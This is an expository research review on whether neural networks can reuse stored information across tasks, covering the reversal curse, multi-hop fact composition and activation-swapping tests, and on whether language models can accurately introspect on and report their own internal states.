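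If only one of a network's computations can use a piece of information in this way, we can't expect the information to help with a new task, and correcting it for one purpose won't correct it for another. The way to test for this depends on whether the information is in the activations, such as the digit the network is currently processing, or stored in the weights, such as facts about people.

### Links between particular contents

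Shea (2023), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes two kinds of computational step. A content-specific step is reliable only because of the particular contents it connects. For example, going straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" usually gives the right answer, but only because dogs bark, and the same step can't be used to work out whether parrots fly. The other kind of step works for any content. Someone who reasons from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" to "Socrates is mortal" can reason in the same way from "all meerkats are skittish" and "Oleg is a meerkat" to "Oleg is skittish".

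Shea thinks ordinary training mostly produces content-specific steps, since learning which pictures to label "train" doesn't help with learning which to label "cherry". These steps run quickly but take many examples to learn. He allows that networks can also learn general steps, and mentions transformer components that attend to whichever word is the object of a sentence.

The distinction between content-specific and general steps predicts what will transfer. A system can use the information in a content-specific step only by taking that step. If it has stored "dogs bark" as a step from dog to barking, it can't get from barking to dogs. A general step should work immediately on any content of the right form, including content the system has just encountered.

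This prediction is about the step, not the contents it connects. Shea holds that people use a single concept, such as the concept of a cat, in both kinds of step. In the odd-and-even network, the step from 4 to "even" is content-specific, but the 4 itself is in the activations, where another computation might use it.

### Facts that work in one direction

The reversal curse is the best-known evidence that networks store some facts in a way that only one computation can use. Berglund, Tong and colleagues described it in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions of celebrities and paired them at random, so nothing a model had read before could help. The sentences about one group of celebrities always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", while those about the other group always put the description first. They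 trained models on these sentences and then prompted them in the opposite order. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

Given Shea's distinction, we would expect this if training builds a step from the name to the description, because a question about who directed the film gives the description and requires the name.

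Swapping the two halves of a sentence isn't always a fair test. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" may not be a valid inverse of "A is B". For example, learning that a robin is a bird doesn't give a model a reason to complete "A bird is" with "a robin". The celebrity test avoids this problem because each description fits only one person.

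Some later models fail in the same way. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found reversal accuracy near zero in Gemma-3 4B, a 2025 model from Google, after ordinary next-token training. They also trained a small transformer from scratch on 20,000 facts about invented entities, 19,800 of them in both directions and 200 only forwards. It still could not reverse those 200. Language models use facts in their prompt much more flexibly, so the difficulty is in accessing facts stored in their weights.

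Networks do better when training hides words and makes them fill in the gaps. BERT-Large, an older model designed for this method, named the right celebrity in 86.4% of reversed questions, and Gemma, trained with an adapted version, did so in 45.0%. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the celebrity's name during training, both scores fell to 0%. The networks could name a celebrity from a description only if training had made them predict names from descriptions.

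### Biographies that questions could not reach

A network can also memorise a text without being able to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained language models on the biographies and then on questions about some of the people. They then tested the models on the same kinds of questions about the remaining people, who appeared in the training biographies but not in the training questions.

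The results depended on how the biographies were written. Allen-Zhu and Li's *Part 3.2* (2023) gives an average accuracy of 9.7% when each person had one biography, and over 96% when each person had five with different wording and shuffled sentences.

A likely explanation is that when each person has only one biography, the same words always come before the employer. The network can then learn to produce the employer from those words, which a question doesn't contain. If the wording and order vary across biographies, the only dependable cue is the person's name, which also appears in the question.

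Mixing questions into training from the start raised accuracy above 85%, even with one biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test, because the model first learns the facts from the questions.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) builds on these 2023 experiments. It uses the same kind of biographies and again treats varied text as crucial for knowledge that goes beyond memorisation. Today's large models are trained on many differently worded texts about famous people, so the problem should mainly affect facts that appear in only a few texts.

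### Why two known facts may not combine

A question that needs two stored facts is a stricter test, because the model has to use the result of the first lookup to do the second. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" and has to say when Barack's wife was born. If it answers without first writing "Michelle", it has to identify her and use that result within a single pass through its layers.

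One obstacle is that a network may work out information too late for other computations to use it. Venuto and Venuto describe earlier research in which the lower layers found the middle entity, such as Michelle in "the year Barack's wife was born", and the upper layers used it to retrieve the answer. A network that has only seen "Michelle was born in 1964" as a separate fact may have stored it in early layers, because "Michelle" was already in the input. In that case, the layers that could supply her birth year have already run by the time the middle layers work out that Barack's wife is Michelle.

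A 2024 experiment by Eden Biran and colleagues supports this explanation. They took activations from a later layer, put them back into an earlier one and let the model continue. The model then correctly answered up to 66% of the two-step questions it had failed. In those cases it already had the information it needed, but had identified the middle entity at too late a layer to use it.

The second step can also fail because the middle entity is in a form it cannot use. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained a GPT-2 on separate facts of both kinds. In terms of the example, they took the activation that led the network to answer "Michelle" and put it where the word "Michelle" belongs in the question about her birth year. The network never gave the right year. Its training had not required the representation of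 "Michelle" as an answer to resemble that of "Michelle" as an input, so the second step could not use the result of the first.

### The identity bridge and its shortcut

Lin, Chen and Xu fixed the network's failures on two-step questions with a very small addition to the training data, which they called an identity bridge. For each middle entity, they added an example with that entity as both input and output, such as "Michelle" followed by "Michelle". On the simplest version of the task, with only one kind of first step, the network then answered nearly all the two-step questions, although it had never trained on one. Accuracy fell steadily as they increased the number of kinds of first step to nine.

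However, the network does not seem to have learned to work through the middle entity. Lin, Chen and Xu analysed a simplified network in which each input token adds a fixed score to every possible output, and the network produces the output with the highest total. They found that GPT-2 behaved much like this simplified network.

In a made-up example, "Barack" adds 5 points to "Michelle" and 2 to "1964", "wife" adds 4 to every person, and "born" adds 8 to every year. For "Barack, wife", "Michelle" scores 9 and "1964" scores 2, so the network correctly answers "Michelle". For "Barack, wife, born", "Michelle" still scores 9, but "1964" scores 10 and every other year scores 8. The network correctly answers "1964" just by adding up scores, without ever looking up when Michelle was born.

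The 2 points from "Barack" to "1964" decide the answer, and they result from the identity bridge. Because of the bridge, the token "Michelle" gives high scores to both "Michelle" and "1964". Training on "Barack, wife" makes "Barack" give "Michelle" a high score too. Gradient descent tends towards solutions in which tokens share patterns of scores, so "Barack" also comes to give "1964" a higher score. Lin, Chen and Xu proved that, under their assumptions, the simplified network therefore answers every two-step question correctly. Without the bridge, "Barack" gives every year the same score, and the network always fails.

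They found signs of the same shortcut in pretrained language models. After a model was trained further on single facts, prompts like "the novel was born in the city of" made it more likely to name the author's birthplace, although the prompt doesn't mention an author. The increase was much smaller for questions that the model still got wrong. A correct two-step answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the middle entity. Leaving out the first relation, as in this prompt, is an easy way to look for a direct link.

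Pushing weights more strongly towards small values during training, or starting with smaller weights, improved accuracy on the harder versions of the task. These changes also brought the activations for "Barack, wife" closer to those for "Michelle", so these networks may have begun to use the middle entity.

### When the middle entity becomes usable

Networks can learn to combine facts if their training also contains two-step questions. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) followed an eight-layer GPT-2 as it learned invented facts and questions that combined some of them. The model first memorised its training data. Much later, it began to answer new combinations of facts that had each appeared in other two-step questions. Later still, it could answer questions whose first step used a fact it had only seen alone, but it never learned to answer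 questions whose second step used such a fact.

To find out when the middle entity became reusable, researchers copied activations from one question into another. Suppose the network is asked when Barack's wife was born, and they copy the activation that should represent Michelle into a question about where Angela's husband studied. If the network can use this activation to answer the second question, it should say where Michelle studied. The researchers counted only that exact answer as a success.

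The transfer almost never worked while the network was still memorising. Yet for facts that also appeared in two-step training questions, Ye and colleagues could read the middle entity from the same activations 92% of the time by applying the network's own output step. The activations contained the entity, but the second step could not use it. As training continued, activations for the same entity became more alike across questions, and the transfers began to work.

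Venuto and Venuto looked for training data to fix the remaining failure in the second step. They showed the network every fact a second time with a placeholder in front, which moved the fact into the position of a second step. The network then learned to answer two-step questions about the 5% of facts it had never seen combined. It failed if only those 5% appeared in the new format, so it apparently needed to see the other facts in that format too in order to connect it to the two-step questions. The identity bridge, used without any two-step questions, produced no correct combinations on their more complex set of facts.

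Larger models trained on ordinary text do combine facts, though with difficulty. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) tested models on a very simple two-step question about birth years. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got about half the answers right, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

Anthropic's much more capable production models do better on well-known facts. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When they replaced the internal signal for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, such replacements produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and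 in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. A direct link from the question to the answer can't explain these cases, because the answer changed to match the new entity while the question stayed the same.

### Moving a state into another task

These experiments suggest a general test, in which an investigator takes an internal state that a network produces in one task, puts it into a run of another task, and checks whether the network uses it there. The investigator has to choose the inputs carefully, because a change in the output can mean several things.

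He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, show how to choose inputs for this test. They built a small language model from separate modules that can exchange information only through a shared channel. One module stores who holds each object, and another stores where each person is. In one story, Jeff has the football in the room, and Bill is at the hospital. In the other, Bill has the football in the kitchen. He and Wu ran the model on the first story and asked where the football was, but replaced the message from the module that stores who holds each object with the message it sent for the second story.

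If the second module doesn't use the message, the model should still answer "room". If the message contains the finished answer and the second module only passes it on, the model should answer "kitchen". If the message contains the name Bill and the second module looks Bill up in its own memory, the model should answer "hospital". The model gave this third answer, which neither story produces on its own, in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without the replacement. In another design, He and Wu found that one model passed on finished answers and another combined the message with its own memory, although the two differed only in their training data. Measuring accuracy, cutting the channel and doing an ordinary swap had given the same results for both models.

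Testing the odd-and-even network this way would require a second task, such as adding 8 to a number and giving the last digit of the result. The investigator takes the signal for 7 from a run that classifies 57 as odd or even and puts it into a run that adds 8 to 34. If the addition doesn't use the signal, the answer stays 2. If the signal carries the finished answer from the classification task, the network might output "odd". If the addition uses the signal as a digit, the answer should be 5, because 7 plus 8 is 15.

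The second task should be one the network normally performs well, since otherwise a failure could mean only that the network can't add. The investigator should also try the transfer at several layers, in case the signal arrives after the addition has run. Repeating the test with other tasks shows how widely the signal is available. One such task is stating the digit in words, though this raises its own problems.

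Gurnee and colleagues ran a broad version of this test. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found a direction in the activations that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model answered each as if the prompt had named China. They tested 16 such functions, whose inputs were countries, months, animals or number words. The answer that fit the swapped-in word became the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

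The method worked best for countries and worst for number words. The failures are hard to interpret, because the model may represent small numbers along directions that this method doesn't find. But in the successful cases, several computations clearly use the same signal, which is good evidence that the information is available. Lindsey and colleagues had also found that some features involved in addition are active in quite different contexts.

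The same experiments show that a signal can be available to some computations and not to others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The computation that writes Spanish must get the language from somewhere other than the swapped direction.

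### One shared state or two copies

When two tasks depend on the last digit, the network may use one signal for both or compute the digit separately for each. Replacing the whole activation can't distinguish these cases. If the network has two copies of the digit, the replacement changes both, so both answers change just as they would with one shared signal.

The investigator should therefore use only the sorting task to find the direction that carries the digit, and then replace or erase only that direction during addition. Replacing it shows whether the addition can respond to the signal, and erasing it shows whether the addition normally depends on the signal.

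| Replacing the sorting signal during addition | Erasing it during addition | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The sum changes as predicted | Addition fails | The two tasks share the signal |
| The sum changes as predicted | No effect | Addition can respond to the signal but has another source for the digit |
| No effect | No effect | Addition uses a separate copy |
| No effect | Addition fails | Erasure damaged something else that addition needs |

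The second row needs particular care, because the replacement may have opened a dormant path like the ones Makelov and colleagues found. To confirm the third row, the investigator should find the other copy and show that replacing it changes the sum but not the sorting.

A language model's count of the characters in a line seems to have more than one form. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a text whose lines all had about the same length. The model broke its own lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers showed up along the directions they had found for words, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect. When they asked for the first letter of the count instead, numbers appeared along those directions, and the same swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". To answer the question, the model evidently produced a form of the count that it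 did not use for breaking lines. The swaps don't show whether it derived this form from the one it already had or counted again.

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether networks that had overcome the reversal curse stored each fact in their weights once or twice. They found that the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. They then trained a linear probe on the differences between pairs of activations, to distinguish a fact and its reverse from other pairs of facts. In Gemma, the probe could not tell reversed pairs from pairs of unrelated facts, and in BERT, it mostly confused them with pairs of facts about the same person.

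This is consistent with the model storing each fact as two separate entries, but the evidence is indirect. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that a non-linear relation could connect the two directions. Even if the activations are unrelated, they might both depend on the same weights. Davies's test for a common cause would be more direct. An investigator could disrupt the components that produce "Daphne Barrington" from the film and check whether the model can still produce the film from her name.

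### Missing knowledge or a missing connection

These failures may occur even though the network has the information, because the second computation has never learned to use it, as Abrahamsen suggested about children's drawing. Biran's experiment supports this explanation, because moving an activation to an earlier layer often produced the right answer. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also concludes that the reversal curse comes from the order in which models learn to predict words, not from a failure to understand inverse relations.

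A network can lose access to knowledge it still has. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, designed a transformer that runs its layers twice and passes the middle entity to the second run as an input word. When they trained it to predict every token, its accuracy on new two-step questions rose and then declined. It failed at the second step, though it could still recall both facts.

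A failed transfer doesn't prove that the information is missing from the network. The information may be there but not connected to the process being tested, in which case that process lacks access to it for now, even if other processes have access. An investigator can study how easily the process could gain access by retraining the network on a small amount of data.

For the odd-and-even network, the investigator could freeze all the layers up to the one that carries the last digit and train only the later layers to recognise multiples of five. They would train a copy of the network the same way, but with the digit signal erased throughout. If the first network learns the task from 50 examples and the second needs thousands, the digit was ready to use and only a connection was missing. If both need thousands, the retraining probably taught the later layers to compute the digit themselves.

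A test of stored facts must leave those facts out of the retraining data. Allen-Zhu and Li did this by retraining models on questions about some people and testing them on questions about others. Models that had first been trained on several versions of each person's biography could answer the test questions, so they had lacked little more than training on questions. Retraining on the same questions did not help models that had seen only one version of each biography. Those models had probably stored the facts in a form they could not retrieve when asked about a person by name.

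The reversal experiment by Coda-Forno and colleagues gives a similar result. The small transformer saw 19,800 facts in both directions, so it had every opportunity to learn a general way of reversing facts, but it still failed on the other 200. Its failure was not due to the lack of a single connection that could serve all its facts.

Repairs that show the network the tested facts again are harder to interpret. Venuto and Venuto used such a repair when they put every fact into the second position. When they did this for only some of the facts that had never been combined, the network learned to answer only some of the corresponding questions. This suggests that each fact needed its own exposure, perhaps because the network was storing a second copy of it. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used an identity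 bridge to raise a 1-billion-parameter model's score on reversed facts from near zero to 50%. The failure therefore isn't inevitable, but given the shortcut that Lin, Chen and Xu found, we can't tell from the score alone whether the model gained access to the facts it already stored or learned a new set of direct links.

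## Testing whether the network can report what it computes

Suppose a language model classifies 7,394 as even, and tests show that its answer depended on an internal signal for the last digit. When a user asks how it decided, the model outputs "I looked at the last digit, which is 4." This is true, but the digit is reportable only if the reply also depends on that signal, and a language model can produce the same words without using it.

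### Where a true self-description can come from

When a model describes how it works, it may be repeating what people write about themselves. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and wrote that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it could not do. Some of the other steps might loosely match something in the network, such as activity related to elephants before the first line. But human writers describe their work this way, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the model was most likely imitating them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious or one that denies it.

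A model can also draw conclusions from its own output. Comșa and Shanahan asked an older Gemini model about its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At a low temperature, the model estimated that its temperature was low because its recent responses had been consistent. They count this as a minimal case of introspection, since the temperature affected the report, though only through the text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that anyone else could judge the temperature from the same text.

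Finally, the model may have learned the fact about itself separately. Many models correctly call themselves transformers because they were trained to. The same problem can affect experiments in which researchers train a new trait into a model and then ask the model about it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to make risky choices also described themselves as risk-seeking. The training examples might have produced the choices and the description independently, in which case removing the preference for risk would not change the description. The forum post *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* calls this causal bypassing, because the cause of the report bypasses the state that the report describes.

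### Criteria for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria that exclude these cases and one other case. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions, privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not account for. Second-order computation means that the model must represent something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". The table applies both lists to the odd-and-even example.

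| Lindsey's criterion | A reply that fails it | Closest condition in Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the description is true | The model used the last digit but names the first | None |
| Grounding: the description depends on the state it describes | The model mentions the last digit because textbooks do | Privileged access |
| Internality: this dependence does not run through text the model has written | The model wrote "ends in 4" earlier and repeats it | Privileged access |
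| Metacognitive representation: the model registers a fact about its state and does not merely turn the state into words | The signal for 4 makes the model write "4" whatever the question | Second-order computation |

Singh and colleagues show why an experiment has to test for privileged access. In earlier work by Li Ji-An and colleagues, a model was given sentences with labels computed from its own activations and learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Simple probes given only the words, before any layer had processed them, predicted the labels at least as well, so the model could have got the labels from the text rather than by reading its own state. When Singh and colleagues computed labels from the activations in a way that broke the link between the labels and the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to chance.

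The two lists differ most on the last row, metacognitive representation. Lindsey admits to having no direct test for it and relies on indirect evidence. If an experimenter stimulates neurons that make a model write "love", the model may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" simply because those neurons make that word more likely. Answering yes when asked whether it notices an unexpected thought seems to require a further step. Singh and colleagues reply that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew unusually large. That report would be accurate and grounded without involving any monitoring in their sense, so they also ask for evidence about the model's internal organisation.

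The first three criteria matter more than the fourth for judging access. If a path runs from the signal for 4 to the word "4", the user learns which digit the model used, whether or not the model represents the fact that it used that digit. The investigator still needs to check that the path is specific to the question "Which digit did you use?" Replacing the signal for 4 with the signal for 7 should change the model's answer to that question but not its answer to "Which digit comes after 2?"

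How often models pass such tests depends on what they have to report, which might be a state an experimenter has just injected, a stable preference, or the procedure they used on a particular input.

### Reporting an injected state

Lindsey tested whether several Claude models could report states injected into them. To find a pattern that represents bread, for example, Lindsey recorded the activations just before a model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the pattern to its residual stream, and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success if the model first said it detected a thought and then named the concept. Requiring this order stops the model from inferring the injection from its own mention of the concept.

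Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, the publicly released models made no false detections in 100 trials. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Since the experimenter changed only the activations, the reports must have depended on them. After an injection of "ocean", the model once denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm, so the injection had affected its words without leading it to report an injection.

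In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". A model that could partly read the injected content should have made related guesses, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald think the correct answers come from the injection itself, because injecting "bread" makes the model more likely to write "bread" in any context.

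Some of the detections were probably false. With an injection at one layer and strength, Qwen said yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the real question, but at many other layers it was just as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* makes a similar comparison with unrelated factual questions and concludes that current open models do not introspect.

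Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but the researchers did not change its activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. The models therefore seem to report that something is unusual, whatever the cause.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) answer that detecting an unusual internal state is a form of introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the state. The two sides differ mainly over what to call introspection. As for access, there is good evidence that some models can report that their state is unusual, but weak evidence that they can report what it contains.

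Zou and colleagues also traced how an injected concept leads to a report. They showed each model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of that word or "none". The words stayed the same and only the first token of the answer counted, so the model could not find the position from the prompt or from its own answer. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right position in 44 to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. When nothing was injected, they correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89% of trials. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in a preliminary test.

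"Gate heads", a small group of attention heads in the middle layers, affect whether the model reports any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position it reports. Zou and colleagues replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another. The models usually reported the position from the router heads' run. When the gate heads' outputs instead came from a run without an injection, the models mostly answered "none", even though the router heads still carried the location. So a model can have the information close to its output and still report that there was no injection.

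### Information that does not reach the answer

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a pattern into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence had been altered. They compared the model's answers with a linear probe's, using weights that the developers had published from many stages of training. The information was present very early in training, but the model could report it only much later. After 8.4 billion tokens, the probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of this training, which used trillions of tokens, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

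The location was also unusually easy to read. Before training, when the network's weights were random, the probe identified the sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled its training labels. A strong injection evidently leaves a trace that spreads through almost any network of this design. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model could report such a trace without having access to anything else about its computation. This ability was also fragile, since the fully trained model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

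Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no reports in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara gave each model questions from ordinary benchmarks, altered one part of its computation as it processed them, and asked whether anything had changed. The design compares the answers with three controls. Sham runs use the same questions but alter nothing, so a model that always says yes gains no advantage. Random alterations that disrupt the output equally show whether the model detects a particular change or only general damage. A copy of the model that receives only the visible text shows how much an outside observer could infer, and a report counts only if it does better than that copy.

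The score was the probability that a model gives a stronger sign of detection on an altered run than on a sham run, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and the models scored 0.5007 across 11,216 pairs of runs. This result excludes an advantage over guessing of more than 0.15 percentage points. In the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the alterations, a linear probe detected them with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. The test could also detect a real ability, since a model trained to report such alterations classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham runs correctly.

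The sham comparison is the most secure part of this study. Ferrara properly matched the random alterations for only one of the eight models and used a weak version of the outside observer. The conclusion that open models cannot introspect on these events also does not fit well with the successes of Zou and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues in open models of similar or larger size. Those two groups had searched for injection settings that the models could report, and they asked where something had changed, not only whether it had. Both differences would make success more likely. A failure to report therefore applies to a particular alteration and question, and it is risky to generalise from it to everything the model might report.

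### Reporting a stable preference

Injections are artificial, and people more often want to know what generally drives a model's decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, and Macbeth preferred whichever condo had the higher weighted total. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

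The researchers then had the models make new choices and calculated the weights those choices implied. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the calculated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Common sense can't explain this, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Without fine-tuning, the same models gave reports that correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because those conversations contained no choices.

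Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose as Macbeth does might also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's tastes, which would be causal bypassing. Singh and colleagues likewise note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as the model makes it.

But a preference is a lasting fact about a model, so the model can report it without monitoring any particular decision. The report is grounded if it depends on whatever causes the model's choices. It would be grounded if one stored preference for high ceilings caused both the choices and the report, but not if each came from a separately stored item, because one item could change without the other. The correlations are consistent with both cases.

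In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for such a shared cause by training open Qwen3 models on the same kind of choices and tracking both abilities. Early in training, the largest model's choices already matched the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). Later, the first figure had risen only to 0.92 while the second had jumped to 0.83, although the training never included a report. Someone testing the model at the early stage would have concluded that it could act on these preferences but not state them.

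The change seems to involve where the network stores the preferences. Atkinson and colleagues had trained small sets of extra weights in every layer, which they then removed a few layers at a time. The effects appeared five or six layers earlier in the network for the later version than for the early one. Perhaps the preferences had moved early enough in the network for the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words to use them. Models can fail at two-step questions for a similar reason, when they identify the middle entity too late for the layers that need it. To test this explanation, the researchers repeated the training of a 14-billion-parameter model that had never learned to report its preferences, this time letting only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers change. Its reports became markedly more accurate.

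They then compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair made choices equally well, but only one gave accurate reports. For each model, they estimated how much each of the extra weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. In the accurate reporters, the weights that mattered most for one task also did more to restore the model's behaviour on the other.

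This is evidence that reports and choices can share a cause, and the test doesn't require anyone to understand or check the reports. But the test can't yet settle individual cases, because the scores of the two groups overlap. A more direct test would alter one stored preference, such as the one for high ceilings, and check whether the choices and the report shift together. The evidence also comes mainly from preferences that researchers trained into the models, in one simple format. Among the Qwen3 models trained in every layer, only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to report these preferences accurately.

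### Reporting the procedure used on one input

A user who asks how a model decided that 7,394 is even wants to know what the model did in that instance. There is much less evidence that models can report this, and there is some evidence against it. For example, one model wrote that it had "carried the 1" when it had added two numbers by a different method.

One of Lindsey's other experiments comes closest to a success. Lindsey placed an out-of-place word, such as "bread", in a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have also drawn on its earlier activations to answer. But its answer concerned whether it had been prepared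 to write the word, not the steps that led to it.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can report which parts of an input affect its answer. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and asked how its answer would change without the hint. About half the answers changed, but the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, and its full prediction was correct in 8.9% of cases. After training on examples of correct predictions, its full prediction was correct in 83.4% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same predictions about Qwen, reached only 58.1%.

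Qwen could have succeeded by inspecting how it used the hint, or by working out what it would answer without the hint and comparing that with its answer when given the hint. Llama would be worse at this comparison just because it answers some questions differently. Qwen would then have privileged access, since it can run its own computation and Llama can't, but it would get the result by repeating the computation rather than by looking at the steps. The same explanation could apply to a 2024 finding by Felix Binder and colleagues that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can.

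The odd-and-even model could not identify its method by rerunning the computation, since checking the last digit and doing long division give the same answer. To test whether a model can report its procedure, researchers need models that solve the same task equally well in different ways. They can already make such models. The networks that tracked shuffled objects, for example, learned different algorithms depending on what they had trained on first. If two language models trained to use different methods in this way gave the same account of their method, at least one account would be wrong, and neither would be good evidence of access. If each described its own method, and the description changed when researchers switched the method, the models would be able to report their procedures. None of the experiments described here has run this test.

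### Whether training reveals access or creates it

Training can greatly improve self-reports. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models on correct reports of half the characters' weights and tested them on the other half. The correlations between reported and actual weights rose from about 0.5 to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also became better at reporting weights that nobody had trained into them, with correlations rising from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

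This could happen in several ways. The model may have had a working path from the state to the answer that was blocked, for example by a tendency to deny having internal states. It may have had the information but no path to the answer, in which case training built one. Or training may have taught the model to infer the right description from something other than the state. Only in the first case did the model have access before training.

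Researchers can test whether a path was blocked by removing the block without teaching the model anything about its states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does this with Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, by removing the direction in the model's activations that produces refusals. Detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false detections rose from 0% to 7.3%. Because the improvement was immediate, much of the ability must have been there already.

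They also trained a single vector that the model adds to its activations on every input. This raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, without adding false detections. Because the vector is constant, it can't carry information about whether a concept was injected on a given run, so that information must have come from the rest of the network. This makes the vector a useful control, just as a simple probe is more informative than a large one because it can compute less on its own.

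The path seems to come from an earlier stage of training. A version of Gemma that had only been trained to predict text reported detecting a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. The study also compared successive versions of another model, OLMo. Real detection first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training it only to imitate good answers had not produced detection.

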